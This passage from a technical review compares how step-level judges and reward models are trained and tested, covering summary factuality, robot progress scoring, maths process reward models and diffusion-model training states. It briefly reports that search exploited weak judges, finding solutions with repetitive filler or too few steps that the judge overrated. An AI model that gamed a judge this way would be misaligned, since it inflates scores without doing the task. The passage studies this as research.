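On XSum, the synthetic training data were almost useless, although there were at least 40,000 examples of each kind. The summarisers made different errors on the two datasets. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article, and most of their errors came from compressing or merging sentences. Each XSum summary is a single, heavily condensed sentence, and 60% of the errors introduced information that wasn't in the article.

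In the bottom row, a judge trained on human-labelled errors from XSum did worse on CNN/Daily Mail than judges trained on synthetic edits. So training on one model's natural errors can prepare a judge poorly for judging another model, though the articles and writing style also differed between the datasets and may explain part of the gap.

Marking which words were wrong also helped. One judge scored 70.9% on XSum when it learned only whether each summary contained an error, and 78.7% when Goyal and Durrett also used the annotators' word-level marks. The summaries were identical, so the gain came from the labels. Step labels similarly show where a mathematical solution goes wrong. A factuality judge has an easier task in one respect, because the article contains the evidence it needs, while a step-level judge often has to work out the correct result.

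Later researchers tried to make the synthetic errors more varied. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), a language model fills gaps in summaries with plausible alternatives. A model trained on these errors made summaries more factually consistent in tests on two datasets and nine summarisers. But this model corrected summaries instead of judging them. It often rewrote correct ones too, so the researchers recommend using a separate factuality metric to decide which summaries need correction.

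### Playing successful videos backwards

In robotics, a reward model serves as the step-level judge by scoring a robot's progress from video. Its training videos usually show people or robots completing tasks successfully, so they lack the states that follow a mistake. DAgger addresses the same gap for policies. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) fills the gap in the training videos by playing parts of successful videos backwards.

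Their reward model takes a written instruction and the video so far, and estimates how much of the task is complete. In a successful video with T frames, the target at frame t is t/T. To imitate a failure, the method cuts the video at a random frame and appends some of the preceding frames in reverse order. For example, if a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup is cut at frame 60 and the next 20 frames run backwards, the robot appears to grasp the cup and then let it go. The target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40.

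Zhang and colleagues had the model rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks that weren't in its training data. The attempts came from policies at different stages of training. The rank correlation with the correct order, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 when the model was trained with rewinding and 0.56 when it wasn't. Policies had visited the states in these attempts, so training on synthetic failures improved the scoring of natural ones.

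The reward model was also useful for training. On eight new simulated tasks, policies trained with its rewards reached a typical success rate of 79%, about twice that of the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, about an hour of reinforcement learning raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the competing reward model, success rose only from 8% to 10%. In both cases the robot also received a bonus for completing the task, so these gains don't depend on the reward model recognising every failure.

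Rewinding uses only frames from successful attempts, so it cannot produce the states a robot reaches when it spills nuts or knocks over a bowl. The method also has no close equivalent in mathematics. Reversing a correct solution would produce true equations in an odd order, whereas a model that fails usually writes a false or irrelevant step and carries on.

### Scoring real robot failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judgments of real robots. They trained the first, ReWiND, on Open-X, a large collection of successful demonstrations. The second, GVL, prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress. The third, Dopamine, is a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically generated progress labels. The test videos came from RoboArena, where evaluators run several policies on the same task and score each attempt from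 0 to 100.

For each pair of attempts with different human scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether each reward model ranked the two attempts in the same order as the human scores did. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and 52% to 62% for using tools.

The models tended to reward visible progress even when the robot caused damage. In a separate test on the researchers' own hardware, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without touching a nearby bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models gave the robot high scores.

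Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of real failures in training, but their comparison doesn't isolate this cause. GVL uses no synthetic failures and still had trouble with the harder tasks, so ReWiND's rewound videos can't be the only problem. Tian and colleagues treat Dopamine as another model without synthetic failures, but Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) say in *ROBOMETER* that it was trained by comparing forward and rewound frames. The training scenes may also have mattered, since ReWiND's rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments when they left out demonstrations from the test environment.

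The scoring method may also have added errors. Tian and colleagues summed the rewards for all frames, which favours slower attempts if the videos differ in length, just as summing success probabilities favours padded solutions.

They then gave GVL examples of real failures in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of what went wrong helped little or not at all. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but didn't help with tool use. When they also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt, accuracy rose by about 10% even on tool use and pouring. GVL generated these rewards itself, and the researchers kept only the sets that ranked the attempts as people had.

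This suggests that examples of failure are more useful when they show where the score should fall, as step labels do for a written solution. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, and GVL was not given simulated or rewound failures for comparison. The experiment is therefore better evidence that failure data helps than that real failures help more than synthetic ones.

### Simulated and recorded failures

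A simulator can create the collisions and drops that rewinding can't. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits each simulated task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disrupts a chosen stage. Turning off collision avoidance makes the robot hit something, shifting the grasp target makes it miss, and rotating the gripper while it carries an object can make the object fall. The reward rises until the failure and then declines. Automatic checks discard attempts that don't go as planned, such as a shifted grasp that still catches the object.

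The full dataset has 26,579 attempts, of which 12,481 came from this simulator and the rest from existing sources. Leaving all failures out of training raised the average error in predicted progress from 0.081 to 0.131, on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed more than half of the dataset, including 1,486 failures by real robots as well as the simulated ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from losing simulated failures, losing real ones, or having less training data.

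The model's error was 0.259 on DROID, the collection of real robot recordings, compared with 0.081 or less on each of the three simulated sources. Real recordings made up only 11% of the data, and they may be harder to score. In a small test on a real robot, adding the model's rewards to an existing reinforcement learning method raised the number of successes in 10 attempts from 6 to 8 for stacking cups and from 4 to 7 for putting a ball in a basket.

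Liang and colleagues trained their model, Robometer, on more than a million trajectories, including many failed attempts by policies. Labelling the progress in every frame of a failed attempt would be expensive, so the model learns to judge which of two videos shows the task done better. A failed attempt then only needs to be labelled as a failure. Successful videos also provide progress targets for individual frames, and rewound videos provide additional failures.

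Their ablation comes closest to testing what recorded failures add to synthetic ones. The scores are rank correlations between the model's rewards and the true quality of the attempts, ranging from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (the same order).

| Training | Simulated tasks | Real recordings from new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress targets only, no failed attempts | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress targets and video comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 |
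| The same, with failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Failed attempts improved the model even after it had learned from comparisons that didn't need them, such as those with rewound videos. In the simulated experiment, the researchers made these failures by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to each action. They made the test failures the same way, which may help explain why the gain was larger in simulation than on real recordings. The training data for the real test included failures by real robots, but nearly three quarters of the trajectories in the sources with mixed-quality attempts came from simulators. Neither this ablation nor DenseReward's measures the effect of real failures separately from that of simulated ones.

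The choice of model mattered at least as much. Liang and colleagues trained an enlarged version of ReWiND's network on the same data, including the failures, and its correlation on the real recordings was only 0.01. Robometer started from a pretrained vision-language model, which evidently made the failures much easier to learn from.

The reasons for using synthetic failures differ between robots and written reasoning. Real robot failures take time to collect and can damage equipment, while a language model can produce thousands of failed solutions quickly. It would therefore be easy to make comparisons like Robometer's for mathematics by pairing a policy's correct solutions with its failed ones. These pairs would not show where the failure began, whereas a simulator records the moment a cup falls.

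## How judges score solutions written by other models

Few developers collect new failed solutions to train a judge for each policy, even though language models can produce them quickly. Most use an existing judge trained on solutions from older or smaller models. Researchers have measured many such pairs of judge and policy, but the pairs differ in several ways at once, and a judge can do badly even on familiar states if its training labels were wrong.

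### Exploiting a judge trained on PRM800K

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how best to use extra computation when Google's PaLM 2 solves problems from the MATH benchmark. The judge they first trained, on PRM800K, was so easy to exploit that even best-of-N selection found solutions it overrated. They suspected the cause was that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K differed too much from PaLM 2's, but they didn't test this.

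They trained their next judge on Monte Carlo labels from PaLM 2's own rollouts and used it for the rest of their experiments. It differed from the first judge in its labels as well as its states, so its success doesn't show why the first one failed. Search could still exploit this judge, even though its training data matched the policy. With large budgets, beam search often did worse than best-of-N, and some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive filler or had only one or two steps.

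### Seven judges on Llama and Qwen policies

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven already trained judges on policies of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

| Judge | Model it was built on | Source of its training solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
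| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
| Skywork-PRM, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | fine-tuned Llama 2, Qwen2-Math |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5-Math |

The policies attempted 500 problems from MATH and the 30 problems of AIME24, a harder competition. The judges guided best-of-N, beam search, and a variant of beam search that splits the candidates into independent groups to keep them varied. Budgets ranged from 4 to 256 solutions per problem.

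When Llama-3.1-8B was the policy, search with the Skywork and Qwen judges improved steadily on MATH as the budget grew. Search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow judges stayed poor and could do worse than majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no judge. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, except that the smaller Skywork judge also did poorly.

The source of the training solutions doesn't predict which judges failed, although Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to unfamiliar solutions. None of the seven judges had trained on solutions by Llama 3.1, yet four guided Llama-3.1-8B well. The RLHFlow judges guided it badly even though they were built on that model. With the best strategy, Llama-3.1-8B solved 80.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 66.4% for majority voting and 49.8% for a single attempt. The 80.6% is somewhat inflated because it is the best of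 many combinations, but the gain must have come from an off-policy judge.

The search results better fit the earlier argument about compounding errors. Best-of-N usually beat both kinds of beam search with the weak judges, but the order reversed with the strong judges.

Comparing the two RLHFlow judges comes closest to isolating the effect of which model wrote the training solutions. Both judges started from the same model and used data labelled by a similar method, although their training objectives differed. One was trained on DeepSeek solutions averaging 333 tokens, and the other on Mistral solutions averaging 237. With the same policy and budget, searches using the DeepSeek-trained judge generated nearly twice as many tokens.

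In one example, the policy had to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The search with the Mistral-trained judge stopped after 890 tokens with the answer 660, which is wrong because it contains 6s. The search with the DeepSeek-trained judge tried numbers one by one and reached the correct answer, 2220, after 2,419 tokens. Each judge gave its search's final answer a score of 0.81. The training solutions evidently influenced the kind of solution the search produced, but one example isn't enough to tell which judge was more accurate overall.

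### Tests built from natural and injected errors

Two benchmarks measure accuracy on individual steps. The first, *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), collected 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The problems come from GSM8K, which covers grade-school arithmetic, MATH, and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. Three out of at most five experts had to agree, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation.

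A judge must identify the first wrong step or say that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves everything scores 0.

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su et al., 2025) tests judges on injected errors. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained a particular type of flaw, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and approved over 92% of the changes. Judges have to assess every step in the benchmark's 6,216 cases. On its combined score for recognising good and bad steps, random guessing gets 50 and people get 83.8.

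Seven judges have scores on both benchmarks:

| Judge | ProcessBench (natural errors) | PRMBench (injected errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 61.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 54.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 54.2 |

Judges rank similarly on injected and natural errors, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the gaps between their scores are very different. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats the small Skywork judge by 4 points on injected errors and by 37 on natural ones. The larger Skywork judge scores even closer to the 7B Qwen judge on PRMBench, within half a point, but that comparison is unreliable because Song and colleagues give the Skywork judge a different score, 36.2, elsewhere in the same paper.

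Some of the difference in spread comes from how the tests work. A judge that guesses will rarely name the right step on ProcessBench, so weak judges can score much lower there. ProcessBench also has harder problems than PRMBench, which uses only MATH. But on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the 7B Qwen judge still leads the small Skywork judge by 30 points.

PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors, and training a judge on correctness does not teach it to flag them. The 7B Qwen judge scored 49.0 on redundancy, no better than guessing, but 78.5 on false statements made with confidence.

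The gap between general-purpose models prompted to act as judges also narrows on PRMBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. On PRMBench they scored 68.8 and 66.8, although o1-mini was tested on only a sample of the benchmark. A benchmark of injected errors may therefore rank judges roughly correctly but give little indication of how much better one would be than another on a policy's own mistakes.

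The two RLHFlow judges had almost equal scores on both tests. Replacing Mistral's solutions with DeepSeek's changed the length of the solutions that search produced but had little effect on how well the judge found errors. Both judges were weak, however, so they may have had little accuracy to lose.

### Label quality

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that labels can matter more than states. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on four sets of labelled solutions and tested each resulting judge on ProcessBench. They also had each judge choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and averaged the accuracy over seven benchmarks.

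| Training solutions | Labels | Number of solutions | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Qwen2-Math | Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2-Math | Qwen2.5-72B | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| PRM800K | people | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows use the same solutions, so the gain of 6.4 points on ProcessBench came from the labels alone. The last row changes the solutions as well. Eight of the twelve models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions belong to the Qwen family, so the Qwen2-Math training solutions were probably more similar to the test solutions than PRM800K's GPT-4 solutions were. The judge trained on PRM800K still found errors best, with less than a third as much data.

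The PRM800K judge's advantage came from the harder problems. On GSM8K, the judge trained with Monte Carlo labels on Qwen solutions led 74.0 to 68.2, but on OlympiadBench it trailed 19.4 to 50.7. There it located the error in only 13% of the faulty solutions and approved only 41% of the correct ones, compared with 36% and 87% for the PRM800K judge. One likely reason is that the completer often fails all eight rollouts on a hard problem even when the step it starts from is correct. The hard label then marks that step wrong, and the judge learns to flag correct steps.

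Monte Carlo labels can also mark a wrong step as correct, when a completer repairs the mistake and reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares Monte Carlo labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. The labels matched the human ones for only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger completers weren't more accurate. The F1 score was 0.70 for a base mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.55 for a general model with 32 billion. The paper attributes this to capable models correcting themselves more.

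In the proposed remedy, another model reads each successful rollout and checks whether a later step revises the step under evaluation. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Suppose seven of eight rollouts from "12 − 7 = 5 pens left in each box" end at 15, while the eighth includes a correction that the owner gave away only 7 pens in total and reaches the right answer, 29. The step's hard label changes from 1 to 0 because its only successful rollout now counts as a failure. With this filter, the 32-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose to 0.68.

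The researchers then trained judges on 128,000 solutions. With ordinary Monte Carlo labels, the judge scored 30.4 on ProcessBench. Filtering the rollouts raised the score to 44.3, or nearer 47 if calculated from the accuracies reported for each set of problems. A further procedure raised it to 57.4. In that procedure, the judge scores its own training steps, its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set threshold, and training starts again. The training solutions were the same throughout, so the whole 27-point gain came from better labels and retraining.

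### Why bad labels can outweigh familiar states

A large dataset averages out most random label errors, but not Monte Carlo errors, which depend systematically on what the completer can do from each state. In the earlier example, a completer that recovers from "5 pens left in each box" one time in ten gives this wrong step a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time. Training a judge on more on-policy data would only bring its score for the step closer to about 0.57, so it would still approve the step at a threshold of 0.5.

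A judge trained on another model's solutions might not have had this step in its training data. But if that data included similar misreadings that people had marked as wrong, the judge would have some chance of rejecting this one.

If the labels are wrong for 35% of the policy's states, roughly the rate in the noise-aware study, a judge that learns them perfectly is wrong on 35% of those states. A second judge might have correct labels but no training data for a fifth of the states the policy visits. If it guesses on those and is right half the time, and is right on all the rest, it is wrong on only 10%. It loses this advantage if the missing share reaches 70%, or sooner if it does worse than chance on unfamiliar states.

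### Finding errors and choosing answers

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the Math-Shepherd judge came last on both ProcessBench and best-of-8, but the other three judges ranked in opposite orders on the two. Of these three, the PRM800K judge was best at finding errors and worst at choosing answers, although their best-of-8 scores differed by only about a point. All four judges did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. This agrees with what Snell and colleagues found, but here the PRM800K judge did well at finding errors, so a poor best-of-N result doesn't mean that a judge can't assess unfamiliar steps.

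The two tests measure different things. Best-of-N counts only the final answer, and many solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step. Among solutions with correct answers, Zheng and colleagues found an error in 3.5% for GSM8K and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A judge that correctly rejects such solutions can lose accuracy in best-of-N. Monte Carlo labels describe success at reaching the answer, so they suit best-of-N better. They suit it best when developers rank solutions by the last step's score, as the analysis of label mismatch predicted.

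Zhang and colleagues also tested judges on the ProcessBench solutions that have correct answers but flawed steps. The judge trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of them, the PRM800K judge in 38.2%, and their own final 7B judge in 53.9%. The final judge's training data included only solutions on which Monte Carlo and model labels agreed. In best-of-8, it scored 67.6% and was the only judge of 7 or 8 billion parameters in their comparison that beat majority voting.

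Song and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.05 between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy, which they interpret as a sign that judges miss flawed steps in solutions that reach correct answers. The evidence is weak because all seven judges scored between 72.7% and 75.1% in best-of-8, so small chance differences could change their ranking.

### Long exploratory reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long trace, in which they try ideas, backtrack and correct themselves, and then a short, orderly answer. Most judges learned only from orderly answers. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined how these judges score the traces.

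Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored solutions to 1,000 problems by DeepSeek-R1 and one of Google's Gemini models. The scores for the two models' reasoning traces overlapped heavily, while the scores for their final answers separated more clearly. The overlap is weak evidence that the judge failed, since nobody had established that one model's traces were better.

A second test measured usefulness. Four judges ranked 59,000 Gemini traces, and Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each judge's top 1,000.

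| Who or what selected the training examples | AIME24 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| random choice | 16.7% | 68.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 67.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3% | 77.0% |
| the same judge, scoring final answers only | 36.7% | 77.8% |
| people | 33.3% | 78.8% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0% | 84.8% |

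The Qwen judges clearly did better than random choice, so their scores carried some useful information about the traces. Showing the 72B judge only the final answers, which resemble its training data, gained just one problem out of 30 on AIME24 and four out of 500 on MATH-500. The gain should have been larger if unfamiliar writing were the judge's main weakness.

Zou and colleagues trained ReasonFlux-PRM-7B on long traces, and it selected much better examples. But they also changed the labels. Each step's target combined the step's similarity to the final answer, its coherence with the previous step, and a rating from GPT-4o. Another target measured how often a policy solved the problem when given an outline of the trace's strategy. The improvement may have come from these targets, the long traces, or both.

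Long traces contain states that PRM800K can't cover, because its labels stop at the first mistake. Suppose a model writes "5 pens left in each box" and then "Wait, the owner gave away 7 pens in total". The second step repairs the first, but a judge trained on PRM800K has no labelled examples of repairs. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) developed a labelling method for such reflective reasoning and report better results than with Monte Carlo labels, using less data.

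### Agents that use tools

An agent that searches the web or operates software can't always undo a mistake, for example after it has sent an email. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories from five models, ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, that each attempted 200 such tasks. People labelled 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. After a harmful step, every later step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake, so the labels cover states after a mistake, which PRM800K leaves out.

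Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. Three strong models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, even though the annotators could consult these models' labels while working. The 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested as judges commonly gave too many favourable labels and struggled to tell harmless exploration from error.

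The judges in this test were prompted general-purpose models, with no step-level training data that could be off-policy. Their mistakes show that judging agents' steps is hard even without that mismatch. Successful trajectories also contained harmful steps, between 4% and 14% depending on the source of the tasks, so labeling steps only by the outcome would mark many of them as good.

A policy's behaviour can also distort comparisons between policies. On the benchmark, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so made fewer follow-on errors. A judge that approves nearly every step would therefore look more accurate on Qwen3-4B than on a policy that keeps trying after a mistake.

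### Factors the measurements can't separate

Problem difficulty is the most obvious confounder. GPT-4o's ProcessBench score fell from 79.2 on GSM8K to 53.5 on Omni-MATH, even though it was prompted rather than trained to judge steps. So a specialised judge would probably do worse on hard problems even if its training states matched the policy's. Harder problems also have longer solutions and less reliable Monte Carlo labels.

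A judge's base model may matter just as much. The four best judges on both benchmarks started from Qwen2.5-Math, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of their results. The base model could also help explain why PRM800K worked poorly for Snell and colleagues, who used PaLM 2, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B became a good error finder when trained on it.

Writing style is harder to assess because Zheng and colleagues removed some of its variation. They had Qwen2.5-72B divide every solution into steps of similar size before the experts labelled them. A deployed judge receives whatever steps the policy writes, so ProcessBench may understate how much unfamiliar formatting harms judges. Liu and colleagues found correct steps that received quite different scores, apparently because of their length.

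The source of the labels usually changes along with the source of the solutions. Changing the labels had a large effect in the comparisons that held the solutions fixed, but none of these papers varied the solutions while holding good labels fixed.

A crossed experiment could separate the factors. Several policies would solve the same problems, and people would label all the solutions by the same rules. Researchers would then train a separate judge on each policy's solutions, starting from the same base model each time, and test every judge on every policy's solutions. Some policies' errors would be harder for all the judges, and some judges would be better on all the policies. If, after accounting for both differences, a judge still did unusually well on the policy it was trained on, the likely reason would be the match between its training states and the states that policy visits.

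## Diffusion models: masked finished outputs versus recorded denoising states

Most language models write from left to right, so cutting a finished solution at any step gives a state that the model visited. Diffusion models refine a whole output over many passes, and the finished text doesn't show what it looked like partway through. Developers can record the intermediate states during generation or construct substitutes by masking the finished output. Both kinds of state come from the same model, problem and final answer, so comparing them could isolate the effect of the states better than comparing solutions by different models.

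### How a masked diffusion model writes

A masked diffusion language model starts with a mask in every position of its answer. LLaDA-8B, the open model that most of the research below uses, predicts a token (a word or part of a word) for every masked position at once, then keeps the predictions it is most confident in and masks the rest again. It repeats these steps until no masks remain. In practice the model often works through the text in blocks from left to right, using this procedure within each block.

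Training does not follow this order. Developers take a finished text, draw a masking rate between 0 and 1, and mask each token with that probability. The model learns to predict the masked tokens.

Suppose the answer to the pens problem is "29 pens are left" and each word is one token. There are six ways to reveal two of the four tokens, and random masking produces all six equally often. A single run passes through at most one of them. If the model's confidence is lowest for the number, it may reveal "pens" first, then "left", then "are", and finally "29". Its halfway state is then "? pens ? left", where question marks are masks. Random masking also produces "29 ? are ?", with the number already revealed, but this run never reaches that state. For an answer of 256 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁷⁵ ways to reveal half.

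LLaDA never changes a token once it has revealed it, so every state in this run is a masked version of the finished answer. Random masking can therefore produce all the visited states, though most of its examples are states the model did not visit. If a model can revise its tokens, masking the finished answer cannot produce the states that contained a token the model later replaced. *MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that masks a revealed token again when the model has become more confident about other positions than about that one. A model using this rule could write "15 pens ? left", mask the 15, and settle on 29. No masking of "29 pens are left" gives a state containing 15, so masked copies of the finished text would not show a judge the mistake it needs to catch.

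Developers use such states to train the generator to fill in masks, to calculate how probable an answer was for policy updates in reinforcement learning, and to train judges. Most of the evidence concerns generators and policy updates, and it doesn't necessarily apply to judges.

### Training the generator

*Stop Training for the Worst* (Kim, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) changes only the positions of the masks. Its method, PUMA, starts with every position masked and, at each stage, reveals the true tokens at the positions where the current model is most confident. Each stage becomes a training example. In the pens example, the model would train on "? pens ? left" but not on "29 ? are ?".

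This avoids the mismatched targets that Huszár found in scheduled sampling, because the revealed tokens and the targets come from the same text. Kim and colleagues proved that the training therefore keeps the same ideal solution, provided the choice of positions depends only on tokens already revealed. They also proved that PUMA's states match those of an idealised model that reveals one token at a time and samples each from its true distribution. Real models make mistakes, and PUMA never trains on the states that follow them, so it doesn't address that part of exposure bias.

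The main experiment used a 125-million-parameter model trained on grade-school problems with short Python solutions. PUMA reached the same accuracy on GSM8K as random masking in up to 2.3 times fewer iterations. Each PUMA iteration took about 10% longer in the tested code, so training was closer to 2.1 times faster. When both versions started from the weights of a left-to-right model, PUMA needed about four times fewer iterations. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter code model with PUMA raised its score on the HumanEval programming test by about 10 points, compared with at most 3 points with random masks.

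Another method, PAPL, keeps the random masks but gives more weight in the loss to the predictions the model is confident in. Changing the states helped in these tests, but PAPL didn't help on Sudoku or the grade-school problems and often made results worse.

MDPO trains on states that contain the model's own tokens. He, Renz and colleagues had noticed that LLaDA sometimes predicted the right answer during denoising and then replaced it with a wrong one. When LLaDA wrote all positions in parallel, it solved 18.2% of the problems in MATH-500. On another 9.8%, its prediction was correct after at least one of the 256 passes, but the final answer was wrong.

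MDPO uses reinforcement learning to correct this. The model generates answers with the same confidence rule it uses after training, and a program checks the complete prediction after every pass. A pass earns credit for improving on the previous prediction and for leading to later predictions that score well. Training uses no reference text, which could supply a wrong target.

The results below are for answers written in blocks of 128 tokens, with 256 passes in total. In the game Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 54 − 48 + 19 = 25.

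| Training | MATH-500 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, no further training | 39.4% | 20.7% |
| Supervised training with random masks | 41.8% | 28.6% |
| diffu-GRPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| MDPO | 42.8% | 70.7% |

The large gain on Countdown can't be credited to the states alone, because MDPO also added rewards for intermediate predictions and trained only on the roughly 10% of problems where the original model had found the answer and then lost it. The trained model also behaved differently, usually skipping the written reasoning on Countdown and giving the answer within ten passes.

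A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about the effect of states. He, Renz and colleagues trained one version of MDPO only on runs that generated text in blocks and another only on runs that generated all positions in parallel. Each version improved most in the mode it was trained on, often at the expense of the other. The method and rewards were the same, so the difference came from the runs. Training on a mixture of both kinds of run gave more balanced results.

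### Choosing states for the policy update

For a left-to-right model, the probability of an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, and one pass calculates all of them at the prefixes the model visited. A diffusion model predicts its tokens from a different state on each pass, so an exact calculation for a typical reasoning answer would take about 256 passes, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Most methods therefore estimate the probability from one or a few states, and have to choose which states to use.

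*Back on Track* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) objects to the states used in two earlier methods. diffu-GRPO masks the whole answer and random parts of the question. During a run, the model sees a fully masked answer only at the start, and it has the complete question then. UniGRPO masks the finished answer at a random rate, which gives states like "29 ? are ?".

The paper's own method, PAPO, records the states during generation and replays them in the update. It replays states more often when the model's predictions there are uncertain, which favours early states. It also gives each state its own reward. To calculate this, the model fills in all the remaining masks in one pass, and the usual reward function scores the result. PAPO adds this score to the reward for the final answer.

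With answers of 256 tokens, PAPO scored 65.6% on Countdown, compared with 53.9% for UniGRPO. On MATH-500 it scored 35.6%, slightly below UniGRPO's 37.0%. Versions with only some of the changes help to separate their effects:

| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, no further training | 19.5% | 32.4% |
| diffu-GRPO | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| UniGRPO | 53.9% | 37.0% |
| Step rewards only | 55.5% | 37.2% |
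| Replay only, all states equally likely | 56.6% | 36.8% |
| Replay and step rewards | 60.6% | 37.6% |
| Replay favouring uncertain states | 57.5% | 36.4% |
| PAPO (all three changes) | 65.6% | 35.6% |

The fairest test of recorded states compares replay alone with UniGRPO, since both reward only the final answer. Replay solved 7 more of the 256 Countdown problems (2.7 points) and one fewer on MATH-500. Even these small differences are uncertain, because Shao and colleagues had to reimplement UniGRPO and reported each model's best result from tests run every 100 training steps.

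Both methods beat diffu-GRPO by more than 20 points on Countdown. Masking part of the finished answer was therefore enough to get most of that improvement, without recorded states.

Replay helped more when combined with step rewards. The combination raised the Countdown score by 5.1 points over step rewards alone, and favouring uncertain states added another 5.0. Without step rewards, favouring uncertain states added only 0.9. Shao and colleagues explain that a reward calculated at one state gives misleading credit when the update is made at another. This is plausible, but they don't specify which states the version with only step rewards was updated on, so the 5.1-point gain is hard to interpret. On MATH-500 with step rewards, favouring uncertain states lowered the score by 2 points, but raised it by 2 points with answers of 512 tokens.

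He, Chen and colleagues' method also updates the policy on recorded states, sampling 16 from each run and again favouring those where the model was uncertain. At 256 tokens, it raised LLaDA's score on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 43.8%, while ESPO, which uses random masks, reached 38.0%. But TraceRL, which also follows the model's own denoising runs, scored only 33.4%, below LLaDA's starting score. On Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from Qwen2.5-7B, TraceRL came within a point of their method. Recorded states evidently don't guarantee a good update, and He, Chen and colleagues didn't test their method with random masks instead of recorded states.

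They also found a problem that recorded states don't solve. In their update, the model has to predict the finished answer from an early state, where it has too little context for many of the tokens. Those tokens get probabilities near zero and dominate the update. Ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 reduced the average gradient size from about 3,200 to 8.

### Judges trained on noised images

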